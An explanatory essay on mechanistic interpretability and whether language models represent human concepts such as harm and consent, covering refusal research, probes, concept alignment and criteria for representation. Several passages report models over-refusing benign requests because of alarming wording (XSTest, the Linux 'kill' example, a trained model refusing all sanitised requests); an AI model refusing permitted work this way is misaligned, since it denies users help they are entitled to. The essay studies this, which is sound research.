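# Mechanistic interpretability and the check for human concepts in AI models

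## What is being checked, and why would alignment depend on it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which numbers a neural network computes between input and output, what those numbers represent, and how they produce the output. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety. An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it acts as its developers and users intend. Some researchers hold that nobody can judge this without first knowing whether the system has the concepts people use to frame their intentions, such as harm, honesty or consent, and that finding out requires looking inside the system. If they are right, judging alignment requires mechanistic interpretability.

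Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. But the model will write an advertisement for either substance alone, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

The model may have represented that someone who followed the advertisement could get hurt, and refused for that reason. Or its training text may have contained many warnings in which "bleach" and "ammonia" appear close together, so that the pair now triggers a refusal without any internal representation of harm. (The model accepts each word on its own, so a single forbidden word can't explain the refusal, but a forbidden pair could.) The user sees the same refusal either way, but the difference matters when someone asks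 for something dangerous in words nobody anticipated, or for something harmless in words that sound dangerous.

Some models refuse requests because of their wording. *XSTest* (2023), a collection of test prompts built around alarming words, includes safe requests with phrases like "kill the lights". Some models refused these requests, and the paper's likely explanation is "lexical overfitting", in which the model reacts to the word and misses the meaning of the sentence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning stop a running program, and the model lectures them on the ethics of ending processes and life forms. The textbook says this problem peaked in 2023 and such refusals have since become less prominent.

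In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), Xue, Qi and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They took a version of Llama 3 without safety training and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They then had another model, GPT-4o, remove the harm from those training requests while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. Before the training, the model refused under 4 percent of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary requests with helpful answers, and giving them four times the weight of the harmful ones, only reduced the refusal rate to 71 percent. The rate fell further, to 45 percent, when the researchers paraphrased the cleaned-up requests so loosely that little of the original wording remained.

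So training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse anything that resembles them. This finding comes from a small model and a narrow training set, and current commercial systems do much better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate while refusing benign ones about as rarely as any recent model. These results make crude word-matching an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the model has a concept of harm or a very fine-grained set of associations that mostly gives the same answers.

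### Activations, directions and features

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of *layers* that each perform one round of calculation. A layer's two main components are attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP contains the *neurons*, hidden units that each combine many input numbers into one.

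An *activation* is the number or list of numbers that the network computes at one point while it processes an input. A single neuron's activation is one number, while a whole layer's activation at one token is a list of numbers, with thousands of entries in large models. Such a list is a *vector*, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

One vector gets special attention. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer's work in two steps, where *h* is the residual stream:

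*h*′ = *h*(previous layer) + Attention(*h*(previous layer))

*h*(this layer) = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Apart from some rescaling that these equations leave out, nothing else changes the stream. Its value at any depth is therefore the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can look in one place for whatever the model has computed up to that point and investigate which component added it.

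The most common proposal for how a list of numbers could represent a concept such as harm is that the concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations. The further an activation points along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers measure this with the *dot product*, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a model's residual stream had only three entries, and a researcher believed the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stood for harm. A request that produced the activation (2, 1, −1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. A request that produced (−1, 0.5, 3) would score −0.2. The second activation scores lower even though it is the longer vector, because almost none of its length lies along the harm direction.

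Researchers first looked for single neurons that represent a concept such as harm, but found that individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things. Many now prefer directions, or entries in a large dictionary that a second network learns from the activations. Any of these candidates, whether a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry, is called a *feature*, meaning a proposed unit of what the network represents. It is only proposed because the candidate may not match how the network represents a concept. Directions are easy to find and measure, but Barez and colleagues point out that some representations don't fit a straight line, and that treating concepts as directions works better as an approximation than as a law.

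Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example of what this approach can find in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations for harmful requests that a model refused with activations for harmless requests that it accepted. The difference between the centres of the two groups gives a direction. They also looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmless requests that it refused and harmful ones that it accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for these mistakes tended to be closer to the group that matched them in harmfulness. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that follow an instruction, they were closer to the group that had received the same response.

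In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, refusing a request and classifying it as harmful are separate events, so a refusal by itself is poor evidence that the model registered harm. The activations at the end of the instruction look like better evidence, but finding two well-separated groups there isn't enough to show that the direction between them represents *harm*.

### Opening the box

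A behavioural test uses only inputs and outputs. To test Claude's refusal this way, someone might ask about the same chemicals under brand names, about other dangerous mixtures, or about household products that are safe to combine, and then draw conclusions from the pattern of answers. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would look inside the model for the computation that leads from the request to the refusal.

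According to Barez and colleagues, a mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internal parts and support causal claims with *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to an activation made to see what changes downstream. A *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, is not mechanistic on its own because it can only establish a correlation. It becomes part of a mechanistic analysis once somebody uses the direction it found to alter the computation. In practice, researchers use the term "mechanistic" loosely, and two pieces of work described that way may support claims of very different strength.

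Lindsey and colleagues examined what happens inside a model between a harmful request and the refusal. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP neurons, with 30 million features, and labelled features by reading passages of text on which each one was active. Then they traced which features fed into which, and tested the resulting explanation by suppressing groups of features in the original model. They found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, which fed into more general features that were active on many kinds of harmful request. These in turn led to refusal features. When the team learned its features from ordinary pretraining text alone, it found very few refusal features. This suggested to them that a model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that later training connects them.

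A feature that responds to many unlike harms is much closer to a concept than to a list of words, so the finding favours the explanation that the refusal draws on a concept of harm. The strength of this evidence depends on the labels, which come from people reading examples, and on a method that, by the team's estimate, gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The team also found that the features most influential in refusals formed several loose groups, so one direction probably doesn't capture everything that goes into the decision.

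Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before the field was called mechanistic interpretability. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman analysed how the internal state of a small language network changed as it read a sentence word by word. In the 2010s, as deep learning took off, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the insides of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Others found neurons in language networks that kept track of quotation marks or brackets. From about 2016 to 2019 researchers trained large numbers of probes to see which grammatical facts they could extract from activations. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined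 into understandable algorithms, or "circuits", and over the next few years the scattered research communities came together under the field's current name. By mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Since then, according to Barez and colleagues, the field has divided over its aims. Some researchers want a complete causal account of a model, while others are content with tools that help to monitor or steer it.

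### Why values would depend on concepts

The argument that alignment depends on concepts comes largely from cognitive science. The claim is that a model can't do what people want, or at least can't do so reliably, unless it divides up the world as they do. This isn't obvious, and nothing so far explains why it would be true.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example. When the same amount of juice is poured into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, a young child will insist that the tall glass holds more, even after watching the pouring. If the child and an adult then try to divide the juice fairly, they will disagree even if both want equal shares, because the child lacks the concept of volume that the adult uses to decide what counts as equal. A machine may also lack a human concept without anyone noticing, since it can still use the right word.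 The essay cites an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues formally that value alignment depends on concept alignment, which means, roughly, that a person and an AI system agree in the concepts they use to describe a situation. The paper uses inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to think about value alignment, in which a learner watches somebody act and works out what that person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), for instance, described value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what the human finds rewarding.

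Alice wants coffee and would much rather get it from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. A learner that has the information that the building is unlocked, and assumes Alice has it too, infers that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

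In symbols, the learner observes a trajectory ζ, the list of situations Alice was in and what she did in each. It also knows the true dynamics *T*, meaning which action leads where. It wants her reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she values it. Bayes' rule gives

P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) × P(*R*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of a reward function, given what Alice did, depends on how plausible it was beforehand and on how well it predicts her actions. To get that prediction, the learner asks what somebody with reward *R* would do if they planned well, perhaps with some random slips, *in the world as it really is*. The mistake enters here. People plan in a simplified version of the world that leaves out whatever they haven't noticed or don't understand. Rane and colleagues call this simplified version a *construal*. If *T*′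 stands for the dynamics as Alice construes them, with the building locked, the learner should be asking about both unknowns together:

P(*R*, *T*′ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T*′) × P(*R*, *T*′)

Now the candidate explanations include "she prefers the bakery and thinks she can't get there," which would explain her walk to the fast-food place well.

How much harm can it do to ignore construals? Rane and colleagues adapt an earlier result on mismatched dynamics. Compare a policy learned with the construal in mind to one learned without it, and measure the reward each would earn in the real task. The gap between them is at most

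γ × *R*max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest difference between *T* and *T*′)

Here *R*max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The difference between *T* and *T*′ is the sum of the gaps between the probabilities they give each possible next situation, for the situation and action where that sum is largest. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, because the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

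This is only an upper bound, though, and it is very high in cases like Alice's. When a person mistakes an open passage for a wall, the difference between *T* and *T*′ is 2, the maximum, so with γ at 0.9 the formula allows a gap of 180 times the largest reward. But no two policies can be more than 20 times the largest reward apart at that value of γ. The formula allows for a large loss of reward from ignoring construals, but it doesn't show that one occurs.

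For that, Rane and colleagues turned to simulation. They built grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks in the way. Some blocks had notches, in a lighter shade of blue, that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow, which makes four kinds of walker. Each kind walked through three mazes. The hard case is the walker who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches, because in two of the three mazes the only way to the pink goal leads through one. The candidate explanations predict different things:

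| Candidate explanation | Maze where pink is reachable without notches | Two mazes where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | goes to pink | goes to pink |
| Prefers pink, does not understand notches | goes to pink | goes to yellow |
| Prefers yellow, with or without notches | goes to yellow | goes to yellow |
| *What the walker did* | *went to pink* | *went to yellow* |

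A learner that infers only rewards can't consider the row that fits, because it assumes that everybody understands notches. It must choose between a preference for pink, which gets one maze right, and a preference for yellow, which gets two. It inferred yellow with confidence, which was wrong. The learner that inferred both rewards and construals correctly inferred pink. The two learners did about equally well on walkers who did understand the notches.

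Rane and colleagues also showed replays of the walks to 100 people and asked them, as true-or-false questions, whether each walker realised that notches were passable and whether it preferred pink. In three of the four cases, 98 or 99 percent got the preference right, compared with 70 percent in the hard case. Across the four cases, people's answers about preference correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint learner and at 0.76 with those of the learner that ignored construals.

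Those correlations rest on four data points each, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence than the raw percentages. And 70 percent is well above chance but far from perfect, even though the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The joint learner had even more help, because its designers had put "does not understand notches" on its list of possibilities and it only had to pick the right item. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list like this would clearly be insufficient outside the laboratory, where countless features of a situation could matter. The experiment does establish that a learner can trust its data completely, reason correctly from its assumptions and still get somebody's values backwards because of one concept. Rane and colleagues see the same problem in everyday cases. Someone who doesn't apply for financial aid may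 not know that it exists, and a driver who drifts towards a car in the blind spot doesn't want to hit it.

The maze example differs from the worry about language models in who lacks the concept. In the maze, the person lacks the concept of notches, and the machine goes wrong by assuming that the person has it. With a model that refuses harmful requests, the worry is that the machine may lack the concept of harm that people have. The mathematics applies to both cases because it requires only a mismatch that the learner fails to take into account, but the remedy differs. A learner that already has the richer concept can allow for someone else's simpler one, whereas a learner without the concept can't include it among the possibilities it considers. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths later came closer to the worry about language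 models by studying how the similarity between an AI agent's representations and human ones affects its learning of human values.

### The precondition claim

Rane and colleagues argue that values depend on concepts. They don't argue that anyone has to open up a model to check its concepts, and their own learner was judged by its answers. The stronger claim, that mechanistic interpretability is a precondition for judging alignment, needs two further steps. Written out, its premises are these:

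1. An AI system can be aligned with people only if it shares the concepts in which they frame what they want.
2. Behavioural tests cannot show that it shares those concepts.
3. Mechanistic interpretability can show it.

Few people defend all three in exactly these words, but each has supporters. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a theoretical paper, bluntly asserts the need for shared concepts, saying that value alignment "stands upon" agreement in how a person and a system represent the state of the world. It argues that training a system on values before that agreement exists only forces labels onto the system, though it accepts that current training methods work where the agreement is already tacitly in place. Been Kim makes a similar point in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection stronger than liking and weaker than love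 that is never romantic and always slow to grow. Kim would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture before an outsider could truly understand the word. Kim argues that people and machines also differ in their concepts, and that interpretability is central to bridging the gap.

The case against behavioural tests starts from the fact that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one with robust features and the other with brittle shortcuts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, argues that training from human feedback therefore gives limited insight into whether a model has internalised the desired values or learned to imitate aligned behaviour. *Concept Alignment*, by Rane and colleagues, draws on an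 older philosophical argument from W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and Quine held that nothing the speaker does could ever settle which. If that is true of a human speaker, a chatbot's fluent talk about harm is even weaker evidence of what concept it has learned.

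Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis becomes necessary when somebody needs to verify *how* a model produces a behaviour. Their examples include detecting intentions that don't appear in the outputs, proving that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. They acknowledge that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues count interpretability among the fields that can measure how well a machine's words connect to the things they describe. But they warn that a model's internal representations may closely match human ones without the model using human concepts in a human way.

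## What would show that a model represents a concept?

Before looking for a concept inside a model, researchers need to decide what would count as finding it. People use "represent" for anything from a weak correlation between an activation and a topic to a proven cause of the model's decisions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning researchers use the word so loosely that almost any causal step between a network's input and output qualifies. By that standard, every model represents whatever it reads, so there would be nothing to check.

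Consent makes a good test case because people often say yes without consenting. A clinic might use a language model to read its messages with patients and decide whether to send each patient's records to a research team. The clinic wants to send records only if the patient consented, which roughly means that they agreed freely, knew what they were agreeing to and haven't since changed their mind.

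### Active in the right places, with the right effects

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines a human concept as one that at least one human uses and can communicate about effectively. Consent meets this standard, and so does smartphone, though it wouldn't have a hundred years ago. The definition doesn't require people to agree about a concept, so a model could match one person's concept of consent and not another's.

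Freiesleben avoids the question of what concepts are and asks what they do. A concept sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. It also lets whoever has it perform certain tasks. A child who has learned addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen before, though perhaps not yet with negative numbers. From these two roles Freiesleben derives two conditions that a part of a model must meet to represent a learned concept:

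- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the model processes instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or changing the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

In these conditions, "represents" means the same thing as it does when we say that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity. The conditions imply nothing about whether the model has a mind.

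Coactivation is weak evidence on its own because instances of a concept usually have other things in common. Freiesleben points out that if the basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, a direction that separates them from the rest may represent "orange" rather than "basketball". In the clinic, most patients who consent will write "yes", so a direction that seems to represent consent may only track that word.

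Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer measures that can expose this mistake. Their example is a brain response that seems to represent the ripeness of apples. If the red apples in the experiment are ripe and the green ones aren't, the response may really be to colour, and the experimenters need a variety of apple that can be ripe while still green. Let *s* be the feature of interest, *r* the response, and *n* some other feature that might explain the response. The entropy *H* measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information *I*(*s*; *r*) is the amount by which learning *r* reduces uncertainty about *s*. Then

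sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)

invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*)

where "| *s*" means "once *s* is known". Sensitivity is high if you can infer the feature from the response. Specificity is high if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response, and invariance is high if the other feature makes no further difference to it. All three run from 0 to 1.

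Suppose half of the clinic's patients consent, and some direction in the model is active exactly when a patient writes "yes". Of those who consent, 95 percent write the word, and so do 5 percent of those who don't. The direction's sensitivity and specificity to consent are both 0.71, which looks respectable. But its invariance to the word "yes" is 0, and among patients who wrote "yes", the direction doesn't distinguish those who consented from those who didn't. Researchers can measure this invariance only if they have thought of the word as a possible explanation. Pohl and colleagues warn that leaving out a relevant feature can make any of these scores misleading.

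Freiesleben argues for the second condition, functional role, using evidence from image classifiers. Researchers had linked up to 37 units of one network to the concept "airplane". In follow-up work, removing such units reduced accuracy on a class of images by only about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, and that they therefore don't represent airplanes. This is an extrapolation. With so many units linked to one concept, the rest may make up for the loss of a few, so removing all of them could do more harm.

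Removing a part can also make it look more important than it is. If a researcher damages the clinic model's ability to read English, the model will stop recognising consent too, but the damaged part needn't have anything to do with consent. Yetman therefore requires that behaviour depend on a state in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. Someone who uses a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, for example, isn't using its information about streets. A convincing intervention on the clinic model would make it treat a refusal as an agreement without changing its other judgements about the patient.

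### Information, usable information and used information

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the ways their fields talk about representation into three levels.

The least demanding level requires only that an internal state *carry information* about something, meaning that the two are statistically dependent and not by coincidence. A reliable correlation is enough evidence. By this standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system. The clinic's model meets this standard as soon as it has processed a thread, because its earliest activations together contain every word the patient wrote. So this level can't distinguish a model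 that has a concept of consent from one that has only received the messages.

At the next level the information must be *usable*, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that the rest of the system could work with, or both. The usual evidence is that a very simple classifier, or probe, can read the information from the activations. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further to make the object's identity easy to read out. Later stages can't add information about the input, but they can make it more accessible. If the clinic model's middle layers put threads with consent on one side of a line and threads without it on the other, a simple probe can read consent from those layers, even if it couldn't from the first layer.

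This evidence depends on assumptions about the system's goals and what kind of readout it could perform. It also doesn't show whether any part of the model uses the information. A researcher might find a clear consent direction even though the model's decision depends instead on whether the thread has a form attached.

The third level requires that the system *use* the state. The best evidence comes from interventions that change the state and predictably change what follows. This level matches Freiesleben's functional role, but meeting it doesn't settle exactly what the state represents. Scientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark moving spots and triggers the frog's attempt to catch them. They still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Similarly, a direction that controls the clinic model's decisions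 might represent consent or just a cooperative tone. Requiring use also excludes information that has no effect yet, such as a foreign phrase someone has memorised by sound before learning its meaning.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. The levels also aren't strictly cumulative, since an experiment can show that a system uses a state without revealing the state's format. But to find out why the clinic's model releases records, you need evidence of use. That evidence may be harder to get than published claims suggest. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers told Baker and colleagues that they thought about representation at a more demanding level than they published at, and none reported the reverse.

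### Being wrong about consent

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that treatment will stop unless they agree to release their records. The patient writes "yes", and the model sends the records. The model seems to have misrepresented the patient as consenting, but under a purely correlational account, it has not. If the model's internal state is reliably active for both free and frightened agreement, it carries information about "free or frightened agreement", and the patient's message is an instance of that. Whatever activates the state becomes part of what it represents, so the state can never misrepresent anything.

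Philosophers know this as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the problem of explaining how a representation can have a definite content even though errors can also cause it. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image, and then reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's visual system still has just as much information about the object's position, because flipping the image loses none of it, so correlation alone would not reveal the error.

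To call a state mistaken, you need a standard other than what triggers it. One possible standard is the state's task. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and if the relevant brain area has the task of identifying other humans, its response to an outlet is an error. The clinic can also supply a task, but then the researcher decides what the state should be doing.

Another standard is based on the state's effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a neural network that has to judge whether things are the same and almost follows a simple algorithm for doing so. When two inputs differ, the relevant part of the network may still enter the state that normally goes with sameness. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs as the same, and this helps explain why it produces the wrong label. By this standard, the clinic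 model's state would count as "consent" because the rest of the model responds to it as it should respond to consent.

Training may also provide a standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports an argument that training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selects organs, and so gives them functions that they can fail to perform. This makes error possible. But if the clinic's trainers rewarded the model for releasing records whenever a patient wrote "yes", the state's function may simply be to detect that word, in which case it worked correctly with the frightened patient. The mistake is then that the trainers rewarded something other than what they meant by consent, and someone checking alignment wouldn't discover this by examining the state's function.

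A model can also make a wrong decision when the information inside it is right. It might correctly register that the patient was under pressure, but a later computation might ignore this or respond to it badly. Baker and colleagues call this misuse and count it as another kind of misrepresentation, one that lies in how the system uses a state. Yetman gives the example of a traveller who has an accurate map but reliably gets lost because they line it up with the compass pointing the wrong way. The clinic would see the same improper release of records whether the model couldn't recognise the pressure or recognised it and released them anyway, but the two faults need different repairs.

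### A concept or a stand-in

A state could respond to the right inputs and influence decisions in the right way without being a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that this is usually the case in deep neural networks. Boge uses a deliberately undemanding definition, in which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation that has at least minimal meaning, explains what its owner can do, and connects to other concepts. Boge draws on studies of Alex, a parrot that could answer questions about how objects differed in colour or shape, including objects it had never seen. On the account Boge adopts, an animal with a concept of one colour must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours.

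A *functional concept proxy* can stand in for a concept in some tasks without having all of these connections. Boge defines it relative to a set of tasks, *T*. Something is a proxy if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in every task in *T*, but fails to do so in at least one task outside *T*. Similarly, a colleague who votes for you at a meeting is your proxy for the vote but doesn't do the rest of your job.

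A small change to the task can expose a proxy. Suppose the clinic's model has learned from threads in which adults clearly agree or refuse, and it handles these without mistakes. It then receives threads from three new patients. One agrees on Monday and withdraws on Wednesday, another agrees after a researcher has lied about the purpose of the study, and the third is a child whose father agrees on the child's behalf. People who have the concept of consent connect it to withdrawal, deception and authority, and can at least see why these cases need thought. A model with only a proxy may release all three sets of records because each thread contains a clear "yes". This test doesn't require examining the model's internals, and Boge accepts that performance alone can justify attributing a proxy.

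Boge's main evidence comes from a 2018 study of networks that generate pictures. The researchers found units that matched trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the pictures contained. That appears to satisfy both of Freiesleben's conditions. But other units produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that no human would learn to connect beds with smudges, and that the generator had therefore probably learned only correlations between pixel patterns.

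This is suggestive but not decisive, since a clumsy painter may smudge every bed and know perfectly well what a bed is.

Boge also expected the claim that AI systems have real concepts to become easier to defend as systems learned from several kinds of input at once. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Raez (2022) already saw evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but held that our ability to identify those concepts is severely limited.

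One failure on a strange case is poor evidence that a model has only a proxy for a concept, because people are also unsure how their own concepts apply to some cases. Many adults, for example, would be unsure whether a drunk patient's "yes" counts as consent. Failures on connections that nearly everyone makes, such as the one between consent and withdrawal, are much better evidence.

### Concepts, facts and principles

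Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a matter of grasping connections, and divide it into three tiers according to what gets connected.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different appearances of one thing. Their example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. The feature's strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model's output identified the model as the bridge. The clinic's model would reach this tier if a single feature was active on "go ahead", a signature on a Spanish form and a nurse's note that the patient nodded, and affected the model's decisions.

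*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and updating them as the world changes. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, keeps an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. A model could recognise consent in any wording and still lack this kind of understanding if it doesn't update its record when a patient who consented on Monday withdraws on Wednesday.

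*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a procedure that generates them. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent, because it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them. A model with a principled understanding of consent would have a general procedure for determining whether pressure or deception cancels an agreement. A model that had only memorised examples of threats might track perfectly who said what but still miss a kind of threat it hadn't seen.

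Finding such a procedure inside a model still wouldn't show that it determines the answer. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run many mechanisms of very uneven quality in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of the final digits. Those mechanisms work together, but mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but they also found that mechanisms responding to the argument's content can outweigh that circuit. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

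Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people take shortcuts too, but people can also notice a shortcut and override it, whereas language models seem to lack this kind of central control. The clinic's model might contain both a sound procedure for judging consent and a shortcut that approves any thread with a signed form. The two would give the same answer on most threads. A researcher would have to examine threads where their answers differ, such as one with a form signed under threat, to learn which one determines the model's output.

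For the clinic's model, the criteria come to this:

| Criterion | Evidence required | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information (coactivation) | Activation varies with consent, even among patients who used the same words | It tracks the word "yes" |
| Usable form | A simple classifier can read consent from the activations | Nothing in the model uses it |
| Actual use (functional role) | Changing the state changes the decision as a change in consent should | The state represents a cooperative tone |
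| Can be wrong | A standard for error besides whatever triggers the state | Frightened agreement counts as a correct instance |
| Wider connections | Sound answers when the task changes | The model ignores deception or withdrawal |
| Conceptual understanding | One feature covers many forms of consent and affects decisions | Each wording has its own unconnected trigger |
| State-of-the-world understanding | The internal record changes when the patient's answer does | Monday's "yes" outlasts Wednesday's "no" |
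| Principled understanding | A general procedure handles new kinds of pressure | The model recognises only memorised threats |
| Decides the outcome | The sound mechanism prevails when mechanisms disagree | A signed form overrides it |

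## Can the concept be read from the activations?

Most searches for a concept inside a model begin with a probe, because probes are cheap. A few hundred labelled texts are enough to train one, and running it takes a single multiplication per text, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. To build a probe for harm, a researcher would go through these steps:

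1. Choose the concept and decide what counts as an instance of it. XSTest, for example, labels a prompt unsafe if a well-calibrated model should refuse it.
2. Collect texts and label each one harmful or harmless.
3. Run the texts through the model and record an activation for each at one chosen place, such as the last token at a middle layer.
4. Find a direction along which the two groups of activations differ, and a threshold between them.
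5. Test the probe on held-out texts, which played no part in its training.

The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract one group's average from the other's:

*u* = mean(*h* | harmful) − mean(*h* | harmless)

A new text's score is the dot product *u* · *h*, where *h* is the text's activation. A natural threshold is the score of the point midway between the two averages.

The alternative is to let a training procedure choose the direction. Barez and colleagues write the general form of a linear probe as

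*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and *g* turns the result into a prediction. In logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no concepts, this becomes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The probe then labels a text harmful if the probability is above one half, which happens whenever *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero.

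### A perfect score for the wrong concept

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates. The first goes up with harm, and the second goes up with words for weapons. A researcher collects harmful requests, which all happen to be about armed attacks, and harmless ones about cooking and homework. The activations average (2, 3) for the harmful requests and (0, 0) for the harmless ones.

The difference of means is (2, 3), so a text's score is 2 × harm + 3 × weapon words. The midpoint between the means is (1, 1.5), which gives a threshold of 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5.

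| Text | Activation | Score | Probe's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful training text | (2, 3) | 13 | harmful | harmful |
| Average harmless training text | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless | harmless |
| Museum label for a medieval sword | (0, 3) | 9 | harmful | harmless |
| Request for help emptying a relative's bank account | (2, 0) | 4 | harmless | harmful |

The probe classifies the training averages perfectly, but it has learned a mixture of harm and weapon words that gives more weight to the weapon words. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the museum label scores higher than the request for help with theft. Logistic regression wouldn't fix it either, because fitting it to the same two averages produces the same dividing line.

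Better texts would fix the probe. If half of the harmful texts were like the theft request and half of the harmless ones were like the museum label, the averages would be (2, 1.5) and (0, 1.5). Their difference is (2, 0), so weapon words no longer affect the result, and with the new threshold of 2 the probe labels all four kinds of text correctly. The model's first coordinate already represented harm separately from weapon words, and the mistake was in the original probe. A bad probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept.

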